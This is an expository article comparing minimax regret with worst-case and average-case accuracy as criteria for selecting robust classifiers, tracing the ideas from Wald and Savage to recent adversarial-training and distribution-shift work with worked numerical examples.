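# Minimax regret and worst-case accuracy as criteria for adversarial robustness

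## What do worst-case accuracy and maximum regret measure?

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing between options when the outcome depends on something unknown. An option's regret in a given situation is how far its result falls short of the best result achievable in that situation, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed it in 1951 as a change to Abraham Wald's rule of preparing for the worst outcome. In machine learning, the options are models, and the unknown is how future data will differ from the training data. In most research on robustness, models are judged by their worst-case accuracy. Judging them instead by the most accuracy they give up relative to what was possible can lead to a different choice of model.

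### Perturbations and attack budgets

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a bank's record of a loan applicant, and assigns it one label from a fixed list. Its accuracy is the share of inputs it labels correctly. Developers usually measure accuracy on test data that resemble the training data, and the result is reliable only for inputs that also resemble the training data. A perturbation is a change to the inputs or their distribution, caused by an adversary or by circumstances.

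Adversarial perturbations can be tiny. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, cite work in which changing a single pixel caused image classifiers to err, and other work in which a sticker on a traffic sign was enough to mislead a recognition system. In both cases the model was already trained and the adversary altered only what it received. (Tampering with the training data, known as poisoning, is a separate problem.)

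A claim that a model is robust means little unless it specifies what the adversary may do. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) therefore gives each input a perturbation set, the set of all changes the adversary may make to it. For images, this set usually contains every change that moves no pixel value by more than ε, the attack budget. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, researchers often set ε to 8/255, which lets the adversary raise or lower each colour value independently by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Other perturbation sets limit the overall size of the change, so the adversary can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

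Inputs often stop following the distribution of the training data without any adversary, for example when a hospital replaces its scanner or a recession changes who applies for loans. This is called distribution shift, and it fits the same scheme if the perturbation set contains whole distributions instead of altered versions of each input.

### Definitions

Write $u$ for a perturbation, $U$ for the perturbation set and $h$ for a model. If $u$ turns each of $n$ inputs $x_i$, with true label $y_i$, into an altered input $x_i^u$, the accuracy of $h$ under $u$ is

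$$\mathrm{acc}(h,u)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[h(x_i^u)=y_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Under distribution shift, $\mathrm{acc}(h,u)$ is the probability that $h$ correctly labels an input drawn from the new distribution. Worst-case accuracy is accuracy under the perturbation that hurts the model most:

$$\mathrm{worst}(h)=\min_{u\in U}\mathrm{acc}(h,u).$$

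Average-case accuracy also needs a probability $p(u)$ for each perturbation:

$$\mathrm{avg}(h)=\sum_{u\in U}p(u)\,\mathrm{acc}(h,u).$$

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of average-case accuracy called probabilistic robustness, which is the probability that the model still labels an input correctly after a random perturbation within the budget γ. This measure can differ greatly from worst-case accuracy. If a classifier labels a photograph correctly under 999 of every 1,000 random perturbations, it scores 0.999 on that photograph in the average case and 0 in the worst case, because the adversary needs only one perturbation that causes an error.

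Regret needs a benchmark, the best result achievable under the same perturbation. Here the benchmark is the accuracy of the best model in the model class $H$, the set from which the learner may choose, though other benchmarks are possible. Regret is the benchmark minus the model's own accuracy, and maximum regret is the largest regret over the perturbation set:

$$\mathrm{regret}(h,u)=\max_{h'\in H}\mathrm{acc}(h',u)-\mathrm{acc}(h,u),$$

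$$\mathrm{MR}(h)=\max_{u\in U}\mathrm{regret}(h,u).$$

The minimax regret model is the one with the smallest $\mathrm{MR}(h)$. In *Coevolutionary Algorithm for Building Robust Decision Trees under Minimax Regret*, Żychowski, Perrault and Mańdziuk (2023) define $\mathrm{MR}(h)$ this way for decision trees, which classify an input by a sequence of simple tests.

Many papers use risk, which is expected loss, instead of accuracy. Loss grows with the size of the error, so lower risk is better. Worst-case risk is the highest risk over the perturbation set, and regret is the model's risk minus the benchmark risk, the reverse of the order used for accuracy. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, risk is one minus accuracy, and regret is the same whether it is calculated from risk or accuracy.

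The effect of an attack budget can depend on the amount of training data. Peng and Yang study regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a label, and assume the true relationship is smooth. They prove that below a critical budget, the lowest attainable worst-case risk has the same order of magnitude as the risk without an attack. Above it, the attack's effect dominates the risk. The critical budget shrinks towards zero as the training sample grows, so any fixed budget exceeds it with enough data.

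The two criteria also differ in whether inputs can be studied separately. If an adversary perturbs each input separately, worst-case accuracy is the share of inputs for which no permitted change produces an error, so each input can be checked on its own. Maximum regret depends on the perturbed dataset as a whole, because its benchmark is a single model that has to do well across that dataset. Altering one input can therefore change which model sets the benchmark for all the others.

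### An example with three models

This example uses invented figures for a model class with three members and a perturbation set with three conditions: no change, a mild perturbation and a severe one. The average-case column gives them weights of 80, 10 and 10 percent.

| Model | No perturbation | Mild | Severe | Worst-case accuracy | Average-case accuracy | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
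| A | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.904** | 0.15 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.873 | **0.06** |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | **0.55** | 0.595 | 0.38 |
| Benchmark | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.55 | | | |

All three models do worst under the severe perturbation, so worst-case accuracy depends only on that column, and C ranks first with 0.55. C is an odd choice because it mislabels four in ten ordinary inputs and beats B by only three percentage points under the severe perturbation.

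Each regret is the benchmark at the foot of the column minus the model's accuracy. A has regrets of 0, 0.15 and 0.05, B has 0.06, 0 and 0.03, and C has 0.38, 0.25 and 0. The largest are 0.15 for A, 0.06 for B and 0.38 for C, so B is the minimax regret choice. Someone who deploys B will never be more than six percentage points short of the best model for the conditions that arise. This guarantee covers only the shortfall, so B may still be unsafe. Under the severe perturbation it mislabels 48 percent of inputs, and its regret there is small only because neither A nor C does much better.

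A has the highest average-case accuracy only because of how the conditions are weighted. If the mild and severe perturbations have equal weight, A has a higher average than B only when the unperturbed condition has more than about 59 percent of the total weight. For C to have the highest average, the severe perturbation would need more than about 90 percent, with the rest split equally between the other two conditions. Choosing C for its worst-case accuracy is therefore much like assuming that the severe perturbation is nearly certain.

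### Adversarial training

The usual way to pursue worst-case accuracy is adversarial training. Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the average loss $L$ on the data as they stand. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the most damaging version of each input instead:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

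where δ is the change to an input $x$ with label $y$, and $S$ contains the permitted changes. Training alternates between the two halves of the formula. An attack first searches for a δ that makes the loss as high as possible, and the training algorithm then updates θ to reduce the loss on the altered input. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent for the attack: it takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and moves the result back into the permitted set whenever a step leaves it. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept an accuracy of more than 89 percent on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 46 percent on CIFAR-10.

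An attack may miss the worst perturbation, so a worst-case accuracy measured by attack is an upper bound on the true figure. A search for maximum regret may also miss the perturbation with the largest regret, so its result is a lower bound. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence that gradient-based attacks will not do much better, but it cannot exclude a rare and far more damaging perturbation in the allowed set.

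Results on CIFAR-10 have improved a good deal since 2017. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models, the latest from 2024, with ordinary classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model labels 75.28 percent of images correctly under a standard battery of attacks with a budget of 8/255, and 93.6 percent without an attack. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5 percent on unperturbed images, so measured against it, the robust model's regret on those images is 5.9 points. The average gap over the 98 models tested with this budget is 12 points. Part of this comes from differences in network design, and the gap falls to 7.6 points when Bunzel compares each model with an ordinary classifier of the same or a similar design. Worst-case accuracy gives this gap no weight, whereas maximum regret counts it as much as an equal shortfall under attack.

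*PRBench* compares worst-case and average-case accuracy across 229 models and seven datasets. Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training raised both but lowered accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Methods designed for the average case kept more of that accuracy but protected less against the worst case. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on random perturbations helped in the average case but left worst-case accuracy near zero. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes ERM as accurate but brittle and adversarial training as robust but conservative. Models A and C in the table are exaggerated versions of the two.

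### Other meanings of regret

Regret in this sense is a difference between two accuracies or two risks, whether or not anyone feels it or learns how large it was. Savage disliked the word because he thought it "charged with emotion", as Orabona (2019) recounts in *Online Learning*. Psychologists and economists study how the fear of later regret affects people's decisions, but the criterion does not depend on that research.

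Confusion with cumulative regret is more likely, because that term also belongs to machine learning. In online learning an algorithm makes a choice $x_t$ in each of $T$ rounds and then incurs a loss $\ell_t(x_t)$. Orabona defines its regret as its total loss minus the total loss of the best single choice in hindsight:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(x_t)-\min_{x}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(x).$$

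The benchmark here is one fixed choice for the whole sequence, while the benchmark in maximum regret changes with the perturbation. Suppose the three conditions in the table occur once each. The accuracies of B add up to 2.29, compared with 2.18 for A and 1.75 for C. An algorithm that used B in every round would therefore have a cumulative regret of zero, even though the maximum regret of B is 0.06.

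Cumulative regret also behaves differently over time. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that a simple randomised algorithm can push cumulative regret per round towards zero, even against an adversary. With $k$ possible actions, $n$ rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, the expected regret per round is at most $2\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$. The algorithm does this by shifting towards the actions that have done well so far. A model that stays fixed after deployment cannot adapt in this way, and repeating the three conditions a thousand times would not change B's maximum regret.

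Statisticians use "adversarial regret" for another quantity. In the work on linear classifiers that Peng and Yang survey, it means a model's worst-case risk minus the lowest worst-case risk that any linear classifier can reach. Calculated from the accuracies in the table instead of risks, it would be 0.05 for A, 0.03 for B and 0 for C. Because it subtracts the same number from every model's worst-case risk, it always ranks models in the same order as worst-case risk, and minimising it would select C.

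## Why minimise regret instead of preparing for the worst outcome?

Both criteria come from statisticians' work between 1939 and 1951 on how to act when the probability of each outcome is unknown. Abraham Wald of Columbia University spent a decade recasting statistics as a theory of decisions. In his theory, a statistician chooses a decision rule, which turns data into an action such as accepting or rejecting a batch of factory goods. The rule's risk depends on the unknown distribution that produced the data.

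### Nature as an opponent

If the statistician knew how probable each distribution was, the obvious choice would be the rule with the lowest average risk. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, held that in many problems such probabilities do not exist, or the experimenter does not know them. It then seemed reasonable to him to choose the rule whose highest risk is lowest. With $r(F,\delta)$ for the risk of decision rule $\delta$ under distribution $F$, this minimax rule is

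$$\min_{\delta}\max_{F}\,r(F,\delta).$$

Adversarial training has the same form, with models in place of decision rules and perturbations in place of distributions.

Wald first proposed the rule in 1939. In 1945 he connected it with John von Neumann's theory of zero-sum games, in which one player gains exactly what the other loses. In Wald's version, nature picks $F$, the experimenter picks $\delta$ without knowing nature's choice, and the experimenter loses $r(F,\delta)$. Wald admitted that nature does not try to increase the experimenter's loss, but since its choice is unknown, he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did. He also had a motive that did not depend on this argument, because minimax solutions helped him prove theorems about which decision rules are worth considering.

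Wald showed that, under general conditions, a minimax choice is also the best choice on average for some set of probabilities. He called these probabilities least favourable, because they make even the best attainable average as bad as possible. For the three models in the earlier table, they put all the weight on the severe perturbation, which is why choosing model C amounted to expecting that perturbation.

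A security engineer has a better reason than Wald had to imagine an opponent, because an attacker who searches for the most damaging change to an image wants the model to fail. Nobody chooses a hospital's next scanner or the date of the next recession to make a model fail. For distribution shift, the argument for preparing for the worst outcome therefore rests entirely on Wald's idea of treating nature as if it were an opponent.

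### Savage's definition of loss

The *Journal of the American Statistical Association* asked Leonard Savage to explain Wald's book to a wider readership. Savage finished the article before Wald died in an aeroplane crash in December 1950, and it appeared in 1951. As Giocoli (2011) recounts in *From Wald to Savage*, it replaced Wald's technical vocabulary with acts, states of the world and consequences, and its first example was whether to carry an umbrella. Let $I(a,s)$ be the income from act $a$ in state $s$, where income can be any score for which higher is better. Savage defined the loss as the best income available in that state minus the income received:

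$$L(a,s)=\max_{a'}I(a',s)-I(a,s).$$

If the income is accuracy, this loss is regret as defined earlier. The rule is to choose the act whose largest loss is smallest.

Savage presented minimax regret as Wald's own principle, although Wald had never written it down. Savage explains the mistake in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first published 1954). Wald defined loss as negative income, but in the problems he regarded as typical, the best act in each state brings an income of exactly zero, so negative income and regret are equal. Savage believed the idea was Wald's until Wald, in conversation, credited it to Savage and said he was tentatively sympathetic to it.

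The two criteria can also select the same model in machine learning. They do so if some model in the class labels every input correctly under every perturbation, because the benchmark is then always 1 and regret is one minus accuracy. They can disagree only if some perturbations are harder than others even for the best model available.

### How a worst-case rule can ignore evidence

Savage thought that the version with the minus sign was "utterly untenable" for statistics, and gave the example of a person with a ladder that may be defective. The figures are the person's income, in units of utility:

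| Act | Ladder defective | Ladder sound |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a new ladder | −1 | −1 |
| Use the old ladder | −10 | +1 |

Preparing for the worst means buying a new ladder, because the loss is then never more than 1. That choice may seem less sensible if the owner can test the old ladder for free. Suppose the test is right 95 percent of the time (an invented figure), and the owner plans to use the old ladder if it passes and buy a new one if it fails. If the old ladder is defective, the average loss is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45. This is more than 1, so the worst-case rule still favours buying a new ladder without relying on the test. A more accurate test would not change this unless it were perfect, and then the two options would tie.

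An owner who minimises maximum regret will instead use the test. If the ladder is defective, the best available income is −1, and the plan falls short of it by 0.45 on average. If the ladder is sound, the best income is 1 and the average shortfall is 0.10. The plan's maximum regret is therefore 0.45, compared with 2 for buying a new ladder without a test.

Savage also discusses an example by the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann that is closer to machine learning. A forecaster watches $n$ tosses of a coin whose probability of heads, $p$, is unknown, and then announces a number $q$ between 0 and 1. The forecaster pays $(1-q)^2$ if the next toss is heads and $q^2$ if it is tails. The expected payment is

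$$(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The second term comes from the coin's randomness, and no forecast can reduce it. It is largest for a fair coin, so a forecaster who prepares for the worst outcome prepares for a fair coin and always gives heads a probability of one half, even after seeing 95 heads in 100 tosses.

Regret leaves out the second term because the best possible forecast would incur it too. Only $(q-p)^2$ remains. With $x$ heads in $n$ tosses, the minimax regret forecast is

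$$q=\frac{x+\sqrt{n}/2}{n+\sqrt{n}},$$

which gives about 0.91 after 95 heads in 100. Before the tosses, its expected regret is about 0.002 for every value of $p$. If $p$ is really 0.95, a forecast of one half has a regret of about 0.20.

Critics of minimax rules called them ultra-pessimistic. Savage agreed about the rule based on negative income, writing that "no serious justification for it has ever been suggested", but denied that the criticism applied to his own version, based on regret. The two examples support him, because in both, unavoidable errors or costs determine the worst case, and subtracting the benchmark removes them. Avoiding this pessimism doesn't prove that regret is a good criterion, and some critics consider it too optimistic.

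### Savage's defence for groups, and his change of mind

Savage did not think minimax regret was defensible in every case. Someone in the 1950s might have been offered an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Accepting and refusing both have a maximum regret of one stake, so tossing a coin minimises the maximum regret. Hardly anyone would have been so undecided, but minimax regret takes no account of what people know about how likely each outcome is. The worst-case rule doesn't either, and it does no better, since it rules out both this bet and the opposite one, which Savage considered a very sound investment.

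He found the rule more acceptable when the smallest maximum regret is small compared with what other serious options could lose in plausible conditions. If an adviser confidently recommends another option, someone who follows the rule can then reply that the most they can lose by their own choice is known and modest, which the adviser cannot say of the alternative. Model B has this advantage over C, because its maximum regret is 0.06 and C's is 0.38.

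Savage's more original defence concerned groups. He thought a single person always has some opinion about how likely each state is and can act on it. The members of a group may disagree, with no obvious reason to prefer one member's opinion over another's. But each member can estimate how much expected income the group would give up by choosing any act other than that member's favourite. The group then chooses the act for which the largest of the members' estimates is smallest, so that, as Savage put it in a 1951 article quoted by Giocoli, "the greatest violence done to anyone's opinion shall be as small as possible".

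In Savage's example, Peter and Paul must agree on one bet about which side won a vote. Peter is certain that 55 percent voted in favour, and Paul that 55 percent voted against. Before betting, they may inspect 1,001 ballots chosen at random. Under the rule, they agree in advance to back whichever side has the majority in the sample. Each expects the sample to support his view and puts the chance of a misleading result at about 0.0008. Without a sample, they could only toss a coin, which each would expect to pick the wrong side half the time.

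A team of developers who disagree about the data a model will meet after deployment is in much the same position. Each developer's forecast is a distribution, and the model's regret under it is what that developer thinks the team gives up by choosing that model. On this reading, minimax regret is a compromise between colleagues and doesn't require assuming that nature is hostile. It also has the drawbacks that Savage listed. An eccentric forecast held by one person counts as much as a forecast shared by ten, and members can gain influence by misstating their views. After the forecasts are in, at least one member will probably want to break the agreement.

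Savage later gave up on minimax rules. In 1961 he called the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure", and his preface to the 1972 edition lists minimax rules among the ill-founded devices used by statisticians who define probability as long-run frequency. By then he believed people should state their own probabilities and use them.

His book already contained a technical reason for doubt. Suppose someone wants to estimate a coin's probability of heads from 100,000 tosses and measures regret by squared error. The obvious estimate is the observed proportion of heads. The minimax regret estimate improves on it by at most 0.64 percent, and only if the true probability lies within about 0.04 of one half. Everywhere else the observed proportion is better, by 3.5 percent when the probability is 0.6 and by more towards the extremes. Few people would accept lower accuracy over most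 of the range for a tiny gain in the middle unless they already thought the coin was nearly fair. However, Savage's change of mind does not support the worst-case rule, which also does not use probabilities and which he had rejected first.

### The smallest distance from the best result

Charles Manski, an economist who studies public policy under uncertainty, has made the best-known recent case for minimax regret. He considers a planner who must choose an action without knowing the true state or having probabilities for the possible states. In *Econometrics For Decision Making*, Manski (2019) observes that an action's maximum regret is its greatest distance from the optimum across all states, so a minimax regret choice is "uniformly nearest to optimal among all feasible actions". Minimax regret thus limits how far the planner's result can fall short of the best possible one, while the worst-case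 rule guarantees a level of welfare.

A choice is "uniformly nearest" if no other choice has a smaller maximum gap. It need not be the nearest in every state. Model A is better than B on unperturbed inputs, and C is better than B under the severe perturbation. The argument assumes that losing a point of accuracy on ordinary photographs is as bad as losing a point under attack. If an error under attack does ten times the damage, accuracy is the wrong measure of welfare, and the planner should calculate regret from the damage instead.

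Manski asks planners to avoid any dominated action, meaning one that some alternative matches or beats in every state and beats in at least one. Beyond that, he sees no clearly best way to choose, and he does not claim that minimax regret is the only rational criterion. Avoiding dominated actions does not settle the choice among models A, B and C, because none of them dominates another.

### What each criterion gives up

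A more systematic way to compare criteria is to list properties that a reasonable criterion might have and prove which criteria have them. The mathematician John Milnor did this in *Games Against Nature* (1951). He considered Wald's rule, minimax regret, Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of giving every state equal weight, and a rule by the economist Leonid Hurwicz that scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. The weight expresses the chooser's optimism. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), Hurwicz had already characterised his own rule by axioms, which he credited to a discussion paper by the statistician Herman Chernoff.

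All four criteria rank every option, disregard the names of options and states, prefer an option that is better in every state, and avoid sudden jumps when the figures change slightly. They differ on four other properties:

| Property | Equal weights | Worst case (Wald) | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new option never changes the ranking of the old ones | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
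| Adding the same amount to every option's result in one state changes nothing | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Listing a state twice changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An even mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The three models in the earlier table illustrate the second property. Suppose a fifth of the images in the severe test are so badly damaged that all three models mislabel them, and that after someone repairs the files, all three label them correctly. Each model's accuracy on that test rises by 0.20, to 0.70 for A, 0.72 for B and 0.75 for C. The repair is no evidence about which model is better, and every regret stays the same. But C's lowest accuracy is now the 0.60 it gets on the other two conditions, so B replaces C as the model with the highest worst-case accuracy.

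Equal weighting does not satisfy the third property. With one third of the weight on each condition, B has a higher average accuracy than A, at 0.763 against 0.727. If the test suite lists the unperturbed condition three times, perhaps in file formats that make no difference to the models, A is slightly ahead, at 0.828 against 0.826. Worst-case accuracy and maximum regret do not change. Hurwicz's rule fails on mixtures because it can score a mixture below both of the options it combines. With a weight of 0.7 on the best outcome, an option worth 1 in one state and 0 in the other scores 0.7, as does its mirror image, but an even mixture of the two is worth 0.5 in both states and scores 0.5.

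Milnor proved that any criterion that has the first two properties, ranks all options, ignores how options and states are labelled, and respects dominance must weight all states equally. Its ranking then depends on how the possibilities are divided into states. A criterion that meets the other conditions and is unaffected by duplicating a state must therefore lack one of the first two properties. Wald's rule lacks the second, and minimax regret lacks the first.

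### Reversals when the options change

Minimax regret can violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that someone who would not choose an option from a small set should not choose it from a larger set that contains the small one. Chernoff considered this failure very serious. In a 1954 passage quoted in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (Manski, 2008), he described a case with four strategies in which the rule selects the third, but selects the second if the fourth becomes unavailable. He felt that an undesirable strategy should not influence the choice among the others.

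*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022), which introduced MRO as a learning method, gives an example that can show such a reversal. The model class contains three functions, and the test data may come from either of two distributions, $P_1$ and $P_2$. Lower risk is better, and $0 < ε < 0.4$.

| Function | Risk on $P_1$ | Risk on $P_2$ | Worst-case risk | Maximum regret | Maximum regret without $f_1$ |
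|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | |
| $f_2$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | **0.5** | 0.5 |
| $f_3$ | 0.5 + ε | 0.4 | **0.5 + ε** | 0.5 + ε | **ε** |

The lowest risk is 0 on $P_1$, from $f_1$, and 0.4 on $P_2$, from $f_3$. So $f_2$ has a regret of 0.5 on both distributions, while $f_3$ has a regret of 0.5 + ε on $P_1$ and 0 on $P_2$. Minimax regret therefore selects $f_2$, but worst-case risk selects $f_3$. Agarwal and Zhang say that $f_3$ is arguably the right choice here.

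The last column is not part of their example and was calculated for this report. Removing $f_1$ raises the best risk on $P_1$ from 0 to 0.5. The regrets of $f_2$ become 0 and 0.5, and those of $f_3$ become ε and 0, so minimax regret now selects $f_3$. Worst-case risk selects $f_3$ with or without $f_1$. Neither criterion selects $f_1$, yet including it changes the minimax regret choice from $f_3$ to $f_2$.

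The reversal happens because $f_1$ is perfect on $P_1$, which gives both $f_2$ and $f_3$ large regrets there. The small difference ε between those regrets decides the outcome, and the much larger advantage of $f_3$ on $P_2$ has no effect. The choice of $f_2$ looks even stranger because $f_2$ never minimises average risk, whatever the probabilities of $P_1$ and $P_2$. It has a lower average risk than $f_1$ only if the probability of $P_1$ is below one sixth, and a lower average risk than $f_3$ only if that probability is above one half.

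### Is a reversal a fault?

Savage illustrated Chernoff's objection with a butcher's customer who buys duck rather than chicken or ham because geese turn out to be available. He agreed that this would be absurd if the rule were meant to find the best option. He defended it only as a rule of thumb for cases where nobody can say what is best. He thought such reversals were quite natural for groups. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might learn that goose is also available and compromise on duck, because some members would now be giving up goose.

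Savage also argued that consistency has a drawback. A rule that never reverses puts all acts in one fixed order of preference. His sure-thing principle is that states where two acts have the same result should not affect the choice between them. If the order also satisfies this principle, the chooser is in effect using personal probabilities. Wald's rule avoids reversals only by violating the principle. For instance, if two models both fail completely under one perturbation, the rule ranks them as equally good, however much they differ under the others.

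Manski replies that a planner needs to choose well from the options available and has no reason to care whether that choice is consistent with choices from imaginary sets. He points out that Chernoff appealed to intuition and never argued that minimax regret leads to worse results. He also shows that apparently inconsistent choices can be sensible, using a farmer with three fields. Corn earns 2 in one kind of season and loses 1 in the other, soy does the reverse, and fallow land earns nothing. The first field can take corn or soy, the second can take soy or lie fallow, and the third can take corn or lie fallow. Suppose the farmer plants corn in the first field and soy in the second, and leaves the third fallow. This looks like preferring corn to soy, soy to nothing and nothing to corn, but the plan earns 1 in either season. The only other plan that guarantees a profit makes the opposite choice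 in every field, so it looks just as inconsistent. Both the worst-case rule and minimax regret select these two plans. However, the farmer makes all three choices at once, so the example weakens the general case for consistency more than it answers Chernoff's particular complaint.

The economist Jörg Stoye, who has studied the axioms behind minimax regret, treats reversals as a sign of ambiguity, meaning that the chooser has no definite probabilities for the states. Someone with definite probabilities would choose the option with the best average, and adding an option with a worse average could not change that choice. A reversal therefore shows that the choice depends on information the chooser lacks. The absence of reversals doesn't show that the chooser has definite probabilities, because people who follow Wald's rule may be just as ignorant and yet never reverse.

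Randomisation removes some of the strangeness. Wald and Savage both let a chooser pick between options at random. If ε is 0.1, a system that uses $f_1$ for a random sixth of its inputs and $f_3$ for the rest has a risk of 0.5 on each distribution. This equals the risk of $f_2$ on $P_1$ and is well below its risk of 0.9 on $P_2$. The mixture with the smallest maximum regret uses $f_1$ and $f_3$ equally often and never uses $f_2$. But Savage showed that, even with mixtures, a new option can displace every option that the rule used before without being used itself.

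Others have tried to repair the rule. In *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, Nordbrock (1974) listed eight properties that a criterion should have and found that none of the usual criteria has them all. An iterated form of minimax regret has all eight, but only in decision problems that meet certain conditions, which Nordbrock used examples to show are necessary.

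### Adding models to the class

Enlarging the model class can change the minimax regret choice in the same way. Suppose a team adds to the earlier three models a fourth, D, trained only on severely perturbed images. D labels 95 percent of those images correctly but only 30 percent of the others, so nobody would deploy it for general use. But it raises the benchmark under the severe perturbation from 0.55 to 0.95, and the maximum regrets become 0.45 for A, 0.43 for B, 0.40 for C and 0.68 for D. The minimax regret choice moves from B to C, which mislabels four in ten ordinary inputs. Worst-case accuracy selects C with or without D.

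A model's maximum regret depends on which other models are in the class it is compared with, while its worst-case accuracy does not. Adding models to the class can raise maximum regret but never lower it, because the best performance in the class under each attack can only improve or stay the same. A low maximum regret may therefore mean that the model is good or merely that the class contains no strong competitors. Two papers can report different maximum regrets for the same model under the same attacks if they use different model classes.

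Savage's analysis implies that adding a model changes the existing models' regrets only if the new model beats the current benchmark under at least one perturbation. A team that records the benchmark for each perturbation can therefore check whether it needs to recalculate the ranking.

Manski's reply to Chernoff is also harder to apply here. The farm largely determines which crops a farmer can choose from, but a model class depends partly on how long the team keeps training new models and whether it counts a specialist like D that it would never deploy.

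## What counts as the best achievable result under a perturbation?

Regret depends on how much information may be used to choose the benchmark. For models A, B and C, the benchmark was the best of the three under each perturbation, as if a developer had chosen it after learning which perturbation would occur. Other benchmarks use more or less information. Extra information can only improve the benchmark and so can only increase regret. It can also change which model has the smallest maximum regret.

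A small problem from Agarwal and Zhang makes the effect easy to calculate. A forecaster predicts a number, and the loss is the square of the error. Under distribution $P_1$ the number is always 0.1, and under $P_2$ it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The forecaster can predict 0.3 or 0.6.

| Prediction | Risk under $P_1$ | Risk under $P_2$ | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
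| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | **0.26** |

Worst-case risk favours 0.6. Regret can favour either prediction, depending on the benchmark.

### Hindsight about every example

The most demanding benchmark is the result of someone who sees each example's label before answering. The shortfall from it is called ex-post regret. Write $\ell(a,y)$ for the loss from answer $a$ when the true label is $y$, and $\mathcal{P}$ for the set of possible distributions. The maximum ex-post regret of a model $h$ is

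$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\ell(h(x),y)-\min_{a}\ell(a,y)\Big].$$

In ordinary classification, worst-case ex-post regret equals worst-case risk, because someone who sees the label can always give it and incur zero loss, so the subtracted benchmark loss is zero. The same holds in the forecasting problem if the benchmark may be any number, because someone who sees the outcome can predict it exactly. Under this criterion, 0.6 is then the best forecast.

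*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2025) describes ex-post regret as formally a worst-case problem with a modified loss. The modification matters when the best result possible with hindsight varies from case to case. The paper discusses a newsvendor who buys papers at 0.1 each, sells them at 2 and must order before knowing the demand. Suppose demand will be between 80 and 120 (an invented range). Under the worst-case rule, the newsvendor orders 80. With hindsight, the newsvendor would earn 152 if demand were 80 and 228 if it were 120. Ordering 80 can therefore earn 76 less than the hindsight profit, while ordering 118 earns at most 3.8 less.

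Control engineers use the same benchmark. They compare a controller, which reacts to disturbances as they arrive, with a clairvoyant one that knows them all in advance. According to *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025), minimising regret relative to the clairvoyant controller can produce less conservative controllers, though sometimes at a higher worst-case expected cost.

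### The best model for one perturbed dataset

Regret as defined earlier, $\max_{h'\in H}\mathrm{acc}(h',u)-\mathrm{acc}(h,u)$, uses a weaker benchmark. It compares $h$ with the single model in $H$ that is most accurate on the whole perturbed dataset, chosen with the labels known.

A model gives identical inputs the same label, so it must misclassify at least one input when a perturbation makes inputs with different correct labels identical. Żychowski and colleagues illustrate this with three loan applicants, two of whom deserve a loan. In the most heavily perturbed of three possible versions of their data, all three applicants have the same income and credit score, so no decision tree can classify more than two of them correctly.

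In the example, one tree classifies all three applicants correctly in the two milder versions and two of them correctly in the severe version. A second tree approves everyone, so it classifies two applicants correctly in every version. Both trees have a worst-case accuracy of 2/3 and a maximum ex-post regret of 1/3. If regret is instead measured against the best single tree for each version, the first tree has a maximum regret of 0, while the second still has 1/3.

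### The best model for a known distribution

A finite dataset contains unpredictable random variation. If a fair coin lands heads 7 times in 10, the best single forecast for those tosses is 0.7, with an average squared error of 0.21. A forecast of 0.5, which is the best forecast for the coin, has an error of 0.25. If the benchmark were the best result on that one dataset, the difference of 0.04 would count as regret.

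Ex-ante regret avoids this by assuming that the person choosing the benchmark knows the distribution but not the examples that will come from it:

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(h(x),y)]-\min_{h'\in H}\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(h'(x),y)]\Big\}.$$

Ex-ante regret differs from ex-post regret only in the position of the inner minimum. *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (Bitar, 2024) takes the minimum inside the expectation, separately for each outcome. Ex-ante regret takes it outside, so one model has to be used for the whole distribution. Choosing the best model for each outcome gives an average result at least as good as any single model's, so ex-ante regret is never larger than ex-post regret for the same class.

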